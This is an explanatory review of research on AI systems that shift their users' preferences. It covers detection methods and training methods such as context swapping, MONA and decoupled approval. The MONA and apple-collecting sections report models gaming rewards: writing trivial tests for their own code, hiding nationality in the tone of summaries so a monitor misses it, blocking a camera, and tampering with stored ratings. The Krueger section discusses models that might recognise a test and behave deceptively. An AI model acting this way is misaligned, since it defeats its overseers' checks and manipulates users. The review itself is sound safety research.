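Researchers have to follow the same users over time to find out whether chatbots change them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describe a four-week randomised study in which OpenAI and MIT did this. They assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that resembles an addiction.

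*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews results showing that people who spent longer talking to the chatbot were somewhat lonelier, socialised less and showed more dependence and problematic use. However, the researchers did not assign how long people talked, so lonely people may have talked more. Also, no group went without the chatbot, so changes over the four weeks might have happened anyway.

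Users do not always grow more attached to a chatbot over time. The same review describes a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. They found it less appealing and told it less about themselves as time went on, and by the end they did not regard it as a friend. That chatbot was much less capable than current ones, and people who have to talk to a chatbot for a study may respond differently from those who seek one out. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that repeated contact makes users more attached or would raise a company's engagement score.

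There is even less evidence that chatbots change what people want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a personalised system could gradually shift its users' preferences in commercially or politically useful directions while appearing to serve them. It calls this "preference laundering" but presents no measurements of it.

OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. This change in what people ask for is a shift in the model's inputs, and earlier replies may have helped cause it by earning people's trust. New users, new features and press coverage could also have produced it, and only the part that ChatGPT's own replies caused would count as ADS.

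## How to detect that a system profits from the shift it causes

Suppose a news site installs a recommender, and over the next year sports fans grow from a tenth to a third of its readers. A World Cup may have brought them in. The recommender may have attracted them as a side effect of showing them articles they liked. Or, because sports fans' clicks are easy to predict, training may have favoured a recommender that attracts them. Only the last explanation involves a revealed incentive for ADS.

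A randomised experiment can rule out an outside event, such as the World Cup, as the cause of an increase in sports fans among a system's users. But to tell whether the system's effect on its audience is a side effect or a strategy that training selected, an investigator needs to know what training would have produced if attracting sports fans had not raised the system's score.

Researchers have proposed four methods that each supply part of the answer:

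| Method | Input | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | A training procedure and a tiny artificial environment | Whether training produces behaviour that pays only through ADS | Incentives that appear only in larger or slower environments |
| Matched comparison | Training runs with and without one component | The extra shift that the component causes | Incentives that both runs share |
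| Estimation before deployment | Records of past recommendations and choices | The shift that a new recommender would cause | Why training produced that recommender |
| Measurement from outside | Volunteers who let researchers alter what a platform shows them | How far the platform can change behaviour | Whether the platform gains from the change |

### Unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two unit tests, a prediction task and a prisoner's dilemma against the agent's own past move, in which influencing the future always lowers the immediate reward. If training makes the learner do so more often than chance, the later gain must have affected training somehow. Real recommenders rarely provide such clear evidence. Showing popular sports articles may bring a recommender more clicks today and also create more sports fans tomorrow, so it would behave the same way whether the incentive to shift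 its audience was hidden or revealed.

Passing the test means little without a control. For example, an engineer can rerun the dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0. The agent should then learn to cooperate. If it still defects, the training is probably too short or too noisy for the test to detect anything.

Passing a well-controlled test doesn't show that a larger system will behave the same way. Krueger and colleagues combined population-based training (PBT) with context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment. This brought cooperation in the dilemma close to its usual low level in most cases, but it did not noticeably reduce the shift in the simulated news service. An engineer who tested the myopic Q-learning agents only from an ordinary start would have passed the algorithm. Even from the special start, only a third of them cooperated, so five runs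 would all have passed about 13 percent of the time. A full-size system may also include steps that nobody thinks to include in the test, such as a yearly choice between competing versions.

Unit tests evaluate a training procedure, not a finished model. A procedure reveals an incentive if a learner trained with it would learn the behaviour, so the test has to apply the whole procedure to a new learner and observe the result. A finished recommender chooses articles for readers and has no move that corresponds to cooperating. Even if an engineer could make it play, its moves would not show what further training would do to it. Testing the procedure lets a company check for the incentive with little compute before training anything large. But the company has to repeat the test after changing details such as the number of learners or the interval between selections, because both affected the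 results with PBT.

### Matched comparisons

In a matched comparison, engineers can train a more realistic system with and without the component they suspect, then compare the shifts. Krueger and colleagues did this for PBT in their news simulation. They paired each PBT trial with a trial without PBT that used the same random seed, a number that determines the computer's random draws. Sharing a seed removes some of the luck from the comparison, although the two runs diverge once PBT starts replacing learners.

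They measured changes in interests by cosine distance. If a and b are the lists of a user's initial and current interests, written as vectors, then

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Suppose a reader's interest in sport and politics goes from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. If the reader lost all interest in sport, ending at (0, 1), the distance would be 0.4. The measure ignores length, so it would be zero for a reader who became twice as keen on everything. This doesn't matter in the simulation, which keeps every vector at length 1, but it could matter on a real site.

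For changes in the user base, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current shares of each user type, P, and the initial shares, Q:

KL = Σₓ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

In the recommender that drives away its difficult readers, the audience goes from half easy and half difficult readers to 90 percent easy ones. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

Swapping P and Q would give 0.51 instead, so a report has to state which distribution comes first.

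Neither measure shows whether a shift benefits the system. If the difficult readers had taken over 90 percent of the audience, the divergence would also be 0.37, but accuracy would have fallen from 70 to 54 percent. An engineer can estimate how much a recommender gains from its new audience by recalculating its accuracy for the original mix of readers. Suppose the recommender has also improved its accuracy on difficult readers from 50 to 60 percent. Its accuracy is now 87 percent on its current audience, but it would be 75 percent on the original one. Better predictions account for 5 of the 17 points it has gained since the start, and the change in audience accounts for the other 12. This calculation does not work for concept shift, because readers whose interests have changed no longer click as they would have before.

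Krueger and colleagues compared shifts at equal accuracy, which removes some of the shift that is only a by-product of better predictions. But systems with equal accuracy can still differ in predictive skill, because accuracy also rises when the audience is easier to predict. Systems that learn more slowly take longer to reach the same accuracy, which gives their users more time to drift, so engineers should also compare runs after equal numbers of steps.

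The method detects only the effect of the component that differs between the systems. Two recommenders that both train on long-term engagement may shift their users equally, even if training has revealed the incentive in both. The component may also increase the shift for a reason unrelated to the incentive. A better control would keep population-based training (PBT) but select recommenders by their accuracy on users whom none of them had served. If the extra shift then disappeared, that would be good evidence that PBT had been selecting for it.

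### Estimating shifts before deployment

Training a recommender on real readers to see how it changes them could harm those readers. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting the changes from existing records instead. Their method needs each user's past slates, the lists of items that earlier recommenders offered, and the item the user chose from each. It has three steps:

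1. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates the user's next preferences.
2. An assumed model of choice turns these preferences and the next slate into a probability for each item. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the items that users actually chose.
3. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it choose a slate, draw a simulated choice from the trained model, add both to the history and repeat.

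Averaging over many simulated futures estimates how the new recommender would change people's preferences. Repeating this with a recommender that picks slates at random gives a rough estimate of how preferences would change without deliberate recommendations.

The assumed model of choice is necessary because records contain choices, not preferences. If u stands for a user's preferences and x for an item's features, the value of the item to the user is their dot product, u · x. For a slate that contains each item equally often, the model is

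P(choose x) ∝ exp(β × u · x)

The number β sets how consistently users choose what they prefer. Given two items with values of 1 and 0, a user picks the better one 73 percent of the time if β = 1, and 98 percent if β = 4. But doubling β has the same effect on choices as doubling the strength of every preference. A change in how consistently users choose can therefore look like a change in what they want, and telling the two apart requires an assumption.

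Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. These users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users in some regions of preference space also chose more consistently than others, so a recommender could gain by moving users there. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 sequences of ten choices. On new sequences, it predicted preferences about as well as a calculation that was given the exact rules for how users changed, even when the network's model of choice was somewhat inaccurate. Larger errors in that model made the network worse at predicting choices, and engineers could observe that drop in accuracy with real users too.

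Predicting the effect of new recommenders was harder. The researchers scored the items that users chose by the users' current preferences and by their initial ones. The difference shows how much of the apparent value depends on the users having changed. The table gives it for four recommenders trained for long-term engagement, two of them with a penalty for shifting preferences:

| Recommender | True difference | Estimated difference |
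|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the simulated users | 7.57 | 4.30 |
| No penalty, trained inside the learned model | 7.64 | 7.29 |
| Penalty, trained on the simulated users | −0.93 | −0.15 |
| Penalty, trained inside the learned model | −0.13 | 0.84 |

The estimates correctly identify the two recommenders that shift preferences strongly, but they understate the effect by over two fifths for the one trained directly on the users. That recommender may have found ways of changing users that the learned model did not reproduce. A recommender trained inside the model can exploit only changes that the model contains, which would explain why the estimate in the second row is much better. If so, the method is least reliable for a recommender that has learned from live users. Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the estimates preserve the ranking of the recommenders. On their combined score,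 the estimates correctly rank the recommenders with a penalty against those without one, where the gap is large, but they reverse the order of the two with a penalty, whose true scores were close.

A large estimated shift also does not prove a revealed incentive. In the same simulation, a myopic recommender produced a true difference of 3.72, about half the long-term recommender's, although its training gave no weight to later engagement. Comparing the two is therefore better evidence about the incentive than either figure alone.

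Real users would be harder to model because their preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world. The network has to predict how people will respond to slates that no earlier recommender would have shown them, so it needs records from many different recommenders. A company that has only used one may not have suitable data.

### Measuring influence from outside

Outsiders usually cannot retrain a platform's recommender or read its records. They can still measure how much people respond to it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure for use in competition policy. Let z(u) be the data that user u produces now, and z_f(u) the data that u would produce if the company took action f, such as deploying a different ranking. Performative power is the largest average change that any available action could cause:

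P = max over f of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Investigators choose the data and the distance to suit their question. To study radicalisation, for instance, they could let z be the hours a person spends watching extreme videos.

Power limits how much a company can gain by steering people instead of only learning to predict them. Let L be the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Every model the company could deploy produces data within P of the current data, so the data from any two models differ by at most 2P, and the loss of a given model differs by at most 2LP between them. Compare the model that retraining selects with the one that would score best after deployment. Deployment can make the retrained model at most 2LP worse than it was on its training data, and can make the other at most 2LP better. Since the retrained model was at least as good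 on the training data,

gain from steering ≤ 4LP

For yes-or-no forecasts scored by squared error, L is 1, so a power of 0.01 limits the gain to 0.04. The newspaper that forecasts concert sales has much more power. If 45 percent of concerts sell out at its current forecast of 0.3, and 80 percent would sell out at a forecast of 1, its power is 0.35. The limit on its gain is then 1.4, which is uninformative because squared error never exceeds 1.

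Low power therefore rules out a large incentive, but high power doesn't show that the company has one or acts on it. Experiments give only a lower bound on power, because they measure the effect of particular actions and the company might have a more effective one that nobody tried. For example, switching X users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised the share who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.6 percentage points, so X's power over that opinion was at least 0.056 among those users. A result near zero would not have shown that X lacked such power.

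Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, were the first to apply the measure to a real platform. They studied the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. More than 80 people installed Powermeter, a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random and recorded about 57,000 searches on Google and Bing over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42 percent on average, and moving it down two places did so by more than half. When the extension combined a lower position with advertisements or shopping boxes, clicks fell by 66 percent.

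The order of the results changed these people's clicks, while their tastes stayed the same from one search to the next. A ranking system that learns from clicks therefore learns partly from the effects of its own earlier rankings. Anyone who assumed a model of choice that ignored position would mistake the lost clicks for a loss of interest. To estimate what would happen if Google changed its ranking for everyone, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues would also need to assume that one person's results do not affect another person's clicks. Hardt and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in their method for display positions. It is more plausible for a single search than for a social network, where people pass on what they see.

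A more recent experiment uses the same approach, but to study publishers' traffic. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States in January 2026 and randomly assigned some of them an extension that removed the AI-written summaries from Google's results. Google produced a summary for about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, people who could see the summary clicked on 0.38 ordinary results on average, 38 percent fewer than the 0.61 clicked when the extension hid it. Agarwal and Sen report a reduction of 39.8 percent in a later article.

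The experiment also shows why evidence of influence is not enough to establish profit. The summaries changed where people went, but over two weeks they had no detectable effect on how often people searched or clicked on sponsored links. Google might still gain over a longer period or in other ways.

### The prisoner's dilemma for language models

In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, David Krueger proposes running the prisoner's dilemma test on a pretrained language model to find out whether it is *consequence-blind*, meaning that it does not act to influence its environment to achieve some further goal. A model that is not consequence-blind might seek power, or deceive and manipulate the people it talks to.

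Language models first learn to predict existing text, which should make them consequence-blind, because their predictions cannot change that text. Krueger mentions several ways this could fail. Training might produce a model that searches for outputs that serve a goal, which researchers call mesa-optimisation. The model might reason according to functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every copy of its reasoning, including its past self. Or it might imitate the planning and scheming in its training texts.

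The main difficulty is telling the model its goal. A prompt could describe the game and its rewards, but Krueger expects failures to be hard to interpret and to depend on the wording. For example, a model told to get a high score could reasonably take this to mean the total over all rounds, which would make cooperating correct. He thinks it is more straightforward to fine-tune the model in the test environment with myopic reinforcement learning, so that it learns the goal from the rewards. A model that kept cooperating would then be acting against its training. Krueger would regard this as fairly strong evidence that the model was malign and would not deploy it until someone had investigated.

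That conclusion needs more controls than the proposal describes. Some of the myopic Q-learners cooperated although they had no goals beyond their immediate rewards, so the fine-tuning algorithm could be responsible for the cooperation. Researchers could check this by applying the same algorithm to an untrained network. Slow learning could also explain the result, because a language model that starts with a firm habit of cooperating might keep it through a long period of fine-tuning, as the strong cooperators in the original test kept theirs.

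A pass would be ambiguous too, because a malign model might recognise the test, especially since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data, and defect to look harmless. Krueger wants to test models early, before they are capable of this, and suggests hiding the dilemma in more complex environments. But the original test is easy to interpret because it is simple, and each added detail gives the model another possible reason to cooperate.

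In the discussion below the proposal, one commenter objects that a model might cooperate because it is imitating an agent that plans ahead. The commenter considers this a central obstacle because nobody can reliably separate a model's own behaviour from that of a character it simulates. One possible sign that the behaviour is the model's own would be that a surprisingly wide range of prompts all lead to it. The reply is to test the model on material too unlike its training data for simple imitation to carry over, perhaps in a carefully chosen invented language, and to verify that the material is that unfamiliar. This could make a failure more convincing, but a model that defects in an invented language may just have misunderstood the game. The distinction matters less for people who use a chatbot, since a model that imitates a manipulator can still manipulate them.

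There appear to be no published results from this test on a language model. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* introduces a benchmark for "consequence-blindness", but uses the term to mean that a model fails to distinguish requests that sound dangerous from requests that would lead to harm. Mainstream models consistently failed in this way, and the paper offers training data to teach them to reason about outcomes. That aim may conflict with Krueger's, because he would find consequence-blindness in his own sense reassuring. A model that has learned to consider the results of its answers might also be more likely to notice that cooperating now brings a benefit at the next step.

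## Training methods that keep the incentive hidden

A recommender that drives away hard-to-predict readers loses accuracy at first and benefits only once they have gone. If another recommender took over the site then, it would get the more predictable audience, and the first would have lost accuracy without benefiting. Krueger and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called context swapping.

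### Rotating learners among environments

Context swapping trains N learners in parallel in N copies of the same environment, or in N similar ones. With learners and copies both numbered from 0 to N − 1, learner i spends step t in copy

j = (i + t) mod N

so every learner moves to the next copy after each step and returns to copy 0 after the last. In each copy it makes an observation, acts and receives a reward. Whatever it changed stays behind for the next learner.

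Two learners in the prisoner's dilemma test are enough to show the effect. One always cooperates and the other always defects. Cooperating costs a learner 1/2 immediately and raises the next reward in that copy by 1. After the first step, the learners earn these rewards at every step:

| | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Without swapping | 0 | −1/2 |
| With swapping | −1 | 1/2 |

Without swapping, each learner faces the results of its own last move, but with swapping, the defector always enters the environment the cooperator has just left and collects the benefit. The two rewards add up to −1/2 in both rows, so swapping changes only how that total is divided. Population-based training (PBT), which copies the learners with the highest scores, would copy the cooperator without swapping and the defector with it.

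Krueger and colleagues suggest using more learners than there are steps between selections, so that no learner returns to a copy of the environment it has already used before PBT compares scores. If twenty recommenders changed sites every week and the company selected among them once a year, each would return to its first site after twenty weeks and get some benefit from the audience it had created there, although the other nineteen would have benefited first.

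In both unit tests, swapping reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly the level of learners trained without PBT. It also worked when REINFORCE replaced PBT as the outer loop, and with the myopic Q-learners, which had no outer loop. A third of the Q-learners had learned to cooperate from their special start, but with swapping none cooperated most of the time. Swapping makes each Q-learner face a state that another learner has set. This breaks the correlation that had misled it, so the advantage of 1/2 from defecting should become apparent.

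The exception was PBT with small populations and frequent selection. With selection after every step, a population of 10 learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not explain this, but it may be due to chance. Under swapping, a learner's latest reward depends more on the previous occupant's move, which is worth 1, than on its own, which is worth 1/2. A strong cooperator can therefore score well by luck. PBT replaces two of the ten learners at every step, so copies of that cooperator can soon fill the population, and ordinary training is slow to change them.

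Swapping failed to reduce the shift in the simulated news service, even though its 20 recommenders and ten-step intervals met the condition on the number of learners. It mainly slowed learning when the researchers did not use PBT. As the copies of the site grow more different, the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another. Suppose that sports fans in one copy click on politics 80 percent of the time and sport 20 percent, while those in another copy do the reverse. A recommender that stays in one copy can be right 80 percent of the time, but one that alternates between them without information about which copy it is in can be right only half the time. Krueger and colleagues conclude that swapping is unsuitable for this environment.

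A real news company cannot copy its readers. It could divide them at random into twenty groups and rotate recommenders among the groups, but each group would provide less data, and the groups would diverge as the simulated ones did. Context swapping also assumes that copies do not influence each other, but readers in different groups talk to one another, and journalists write more of what gets clicks anywhere on the site. A recommender that changed one group could therefore partly change the next group it served, and so receive some of the benefit.

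### What a myopic learner cannot do

Engineers can avoid using copies by training a learner only on its immediate reward. This hides the incentive from gradient descent in the unit tests, though an outer loop or a correlation between successive actions can reveal it again. However, the learner gets no credit for useful preparation. For example, a myopic programming assistant would have no incentive to write careful tests before writing code unless someone rewarded the tests themselves.

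Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep the short horizon without giving up planning. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer judges how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, and the learner receives this judgement immediately as part of its reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner in state s₀ learns to choose actions that maximise

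r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

A MONA learner maximises only

r(s₀, a₀) + A(s₀, a₀)

where A is the overseer's approval. If an editor served as overseer for a recommender, it could learn to show a demanding article that few people click today, provided the editor expected readers to value it later. It would not learn to drive readers away unless the editor approved of recommendations that did so, because their later absence never enters the reward.

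Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA at Google DeepMind to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They distinguish single-step hacks from multi-step hacks, in which at least two steps are jointly necessary. MONA targets multi-step hacks, such as giving up accuracy now to get a more predictable audience later. They use the graphical criterion for instrumental control incentives to prove that a MONA learner has no such incentive over later states or rewards. It still has one over the immediate result of its action and the approval it receives.

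### Three experiments with MONA

In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. The reward for the code depended on how many of these tests it passed. Since the tests became part of the model's next input, the model could write tests that made its second task easier, which is a small case of ADS.

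Ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to write tests that its own code could easily pass. After about 500 training steps, when asked to sort a list, the model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model received the same rewards, but the reward for the code did not affect how it learned to write tests, and it wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA models earned less of the reward used in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it was already too good at these problems to improve. They believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

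The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. By construction, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, whereas it matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

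0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this, although the monitor almost never penalised them. They had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully if the applicant was English. Their performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. The MONA models scored about 0.4, and the change did not affect their score.

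This is good evidence that a model can learn to pass information to its own next step in a form that a monitor misses, but weaker evidence that the monitor taught the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned more reward for mentioning nationality, yet it still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

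The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both and earn nearly twice as much. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this, while MONA agents pushed in a single box. MONA training also corrected agents that started out always blocking the camera, so it can remove the behavior as well as keep agents from discovering it.

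Myopia also had a drawback in the grid, where agents without approval could learn the task only with a longer planning horizon. With approval, the myopic agent did well, but less consistently when the researchers added random errors to it. They had calculated the approval from a policy that already did exactly what they wanted, so the experiment does not show whether a human overseer could provide equally useful guidance.

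A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents competed in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. These agents tried several ways of coordinating but then went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did.

### How approval can reveal the incentive again

The overseer must judge an action without using its actual consequences. Farquhar and colleagues tested a setup that broke this rule. A frozen copy of the model read each loan summary and made the decision, and they used the result as approval. The model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality, so the multi-step hack returned despite the myopic training. In the extreme case, an overseer who carried out the whole plan and reported the final reward would recreate ordinary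 reinforcement learning.

Better forecasts can also cause trouble. The researchers imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each loan summary will do. Traders who notice the nationality hidden in a summary would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. A company that used a model of return visits as the overseer for its recommender would take the same risk. The model would give a high rating to an article that made readers dependent on the site, because they would be likely to come back.

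Even with suitable approval, MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA's protection therefore depends on what counts as a step. If a company treats a whole conversation with a chatbot as one step, training still rewards the chatbot for influencing the user early on to get a better rating at the end.

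How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer's foresight. If approval equals the future reward that an optimal agent would earn, and training works perfectly, MONA finds an optimal policy. If approval equals the future reward that a particular expert would earn, the learner does at least as well as that expert. But it will miss good plans that the overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this loss of performance, they advised in January 2025 against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

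Engineers can compromise by letting the learner plan a few steps ahead. In the camera grid, a longer horizon made agents more capable but also more likely to block the camera. Looking further ahead can also lead to a worse result. Farquhar and colleagues construct an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the path worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the path worth −91. A myopic agent could also stumble into a multi-step hack by chance if the first move looked good in the short term. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks.

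### Rating an action that the learner did not take

A MONA learner can still gain by influencing the approval of its current action. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a way to remove this incentive. Their example is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are, and could learn to make the user's preferences easier to satisfy. They call this kind of influence over feedback *tampering*. At each step, their method works as follows:

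1. The learner draws two actions independently from its policy, a and k.
2. It carries out a, but not k.
3. A supervisor rates how good k would have been in that situation, taking its long-term effects into account.
4. Training makes k more or less likely according to the rating and gives no weight to later ratings.

Suppose an assistant can do useful work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the supervisor gives at that step. If the supervisor rated the action taken, work would get 1 and tampering 10, so the assistant would learn to tamper. Now suppose that it draws two actions, and that each is equally likely to be work or tampering. Half of all ratings are 10 too high, whichever action the supervisor is rating. The average ratings are

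work: 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

tampering: 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

Work is again better by 1, as it should be.

The general argument uses policy gradients. Let δ be the true approval of k, c the amount that tampering adds, and g(k) the change in the policy's parameters that makes k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ + c) g(k)] = E[δ g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)]

The equation holds because c depends on the action taken, which the learner drew independently of k. The last factor, E[g(k)], is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. The learner therefore receives, on average, the same update as if nobody had tampered. Uesato and colleagues also prove that a Q-learning version converges to the actions with the highest approval if it keeps a separate estimate for each situation and corrects for how often the supervisor rates each action.

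An action can still change later ratings. In the researchers' three-dimensional test environment, each rating was stored as the distance between two movable blocks. Moving one block corrupted only the next rating, but moving the other corrupted all the ratings that followed. The agent gets no credit for changing later ratings, because each update uses only the current rating and concerns an action drawn separately. But nothing discourages the agent from disturbing the blocks by accident.

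The agents' task was to collect apples. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored rating ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The table gives the results for agents trained with different kinds of feedback:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
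| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that no action could corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from tampering, so its 6 percent is roughly the rate at which agents disturb the blocks by accident. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. Myopic training on approval produced much of the improvement even without decoupling. Agents trained that way tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not go looking for the blocks. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so this experiment, like the camera grid, assumes an overseer with excellent foresight.

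### Where the guarantee fails for people

The proof assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all actions by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which specifically raise their own ratings.

Changes in people's preferences are often of this kind. If a recommender turns someone into a conspiracy theorist, they will rate conspiracy theories more highly, but probably not gardening videos. In the example with the assistant, suppose tampering adds 10 only when the supervisor is rating tampering. If the assistant tampers half the time, tampering gets an average rating of 5, compared with 1 for work, so training reinforces it. If it tampers only 5 percent of the time, the average is 0.5 and training discourages it. The threshold in this example is 10 percent. Uesato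 and colleagues similarly suspect that their method can still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work. Lasting changes would be harder to handle, because the effects of rare actions could accumulate.

Supervisors may also find it hard to rate an action whose results they never see. A chatbot's supervisor has to read a reply to rate it, so a manipulative reply could influence the rating even if the chatbot never sends it to the user.

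### What each method leaves exposed

These methods hide different opportunities, and mostly from different parts of training:

| Method | What it hides | Where it hides it | What could reveal the incentive again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context swapping | The benefit of changing one's own environment | Mainly selection among the rotating learners | Copies that affect each other, or selection between whole groups |
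| Myopic training | Later rewards | The inner loop | An outer loop, or correlated actions |
| MONA | Later rewards, except through the overseer's judgement | The inner loop | Approval based on outcomes, or an outer loop |
| Decoupled approval | The effect of an action on its own rating | The inner loop | Effects specific to the action rated, or an outer loop |

In the dilemma, context swapping lowers a cooperator's score relative to a defector in the same rotation, but two cooperators earn a combined 0 per step and two defectors earn a combined −1. A company that ran several rotations and kept the one with the highest total would therefore select for cooperation again.

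MONA has the opposite weakness. Suppose a company trains ten recommenders with MONA, keeps the one with the highest accuracy after six months, and trains the next ten from it. The proof that MONA removes the incentive covers only the reward and approval used in training. If the diagram also counts the six-month score as utility, a path runs from today's article through tomorrow's audience to that score. Choosing once among ten similar recommenders may have little effect, but repeating the choice over many generations could reveal the incentive. Rotating the recommenders among groups of readers during the six months would help, to the extent that the groups stayed similar and separate.

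Decoupled approval offers no protection if the company compares finished systems by the ratings they receive. In the apple environment, tampering raised the observed returns of ordinary agents to roughly 300 times the usual scale. If even one candidate tampered this way, the company would choose it. It would be safer to have supervisors rate what each candidate would do in recorded situations that none of the candidates had influenced. The company could then no longer measure long-term effects and would have to rely on the supervisors' judgement of them.

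## Objectives that exclude or penalise the shift

Context swapping and myopic training limit which consequences count in a recommender's training, so that it isn't rewarded for changes in its users. This can also remove useful foresight. Another approach lets the recommender plan ahead but calculates its score as if its users' preferences had not responded to its actions. In their 2022 paper on delicate states, Farquhar and colleagues call this a path-specific objective, because it rewards an action only for effects along certain paths in the causal diagram.

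### Scoring an action as if preferences had not responded

The designers first divide the state of the world into a robust part, which the system may influence, and a delicate part, Z, which it should not use as a means to an end. Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons why a reward for Z may be hard to write. There may be no defensible ranking of political beliefs, for instance, or the designers may be unable to describe the ranking they have in mind. The system might be able to disable whatever enforces the reward. The law might forbid the system to pursue a certain outcome, such as a higher market price for an asset. Designers may also want to separate roles, as when a judge is expected to apply the law regardless of the political consequences.

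The designers then choose a default action, ā. If Z(a) is the course that the delicate state takes after action a, the ordinary objective is

E[U(a, Z(a))]

and the path-specific objective is

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

When the score is computed, the action a keeps its real effect on everything except the delicate state, which follows the course Z(ā) it would have taken under the default action ā. Since a cannot change Z(ā), it cannot affect the score through the delicate state, so the system has no instrumental control incentive over that state.

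A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives an example that also works in a shorter version with two steps. A site suggests two posts in a row, and a reader who does not click on the first one leaves. Readers click on a post about cats with probability 0.5 and on one about pandas with probability 0.4. But anyone who clicks on a panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they are certain to click on the next one. Let the reader's presence on the site be robust, their interest in pandas delicate, and the default a post about cats. The expected numbers of clicks are

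| Posts shown | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Cats, cats | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| Pandas, pandas | 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80 | 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.56 |

Showing one of each scores at most 0.70 under either objective, so pandas score highest under the ordinary objective and cats under the path-specific one. With the path-specific objective, the site gets 0.05 fewer clicks per reader. Farquhar and colleagues would not count this as a mistake, because clicks leave out part of what the designers care about. The recommender still shows pandas to readers who already like them when they arrive.

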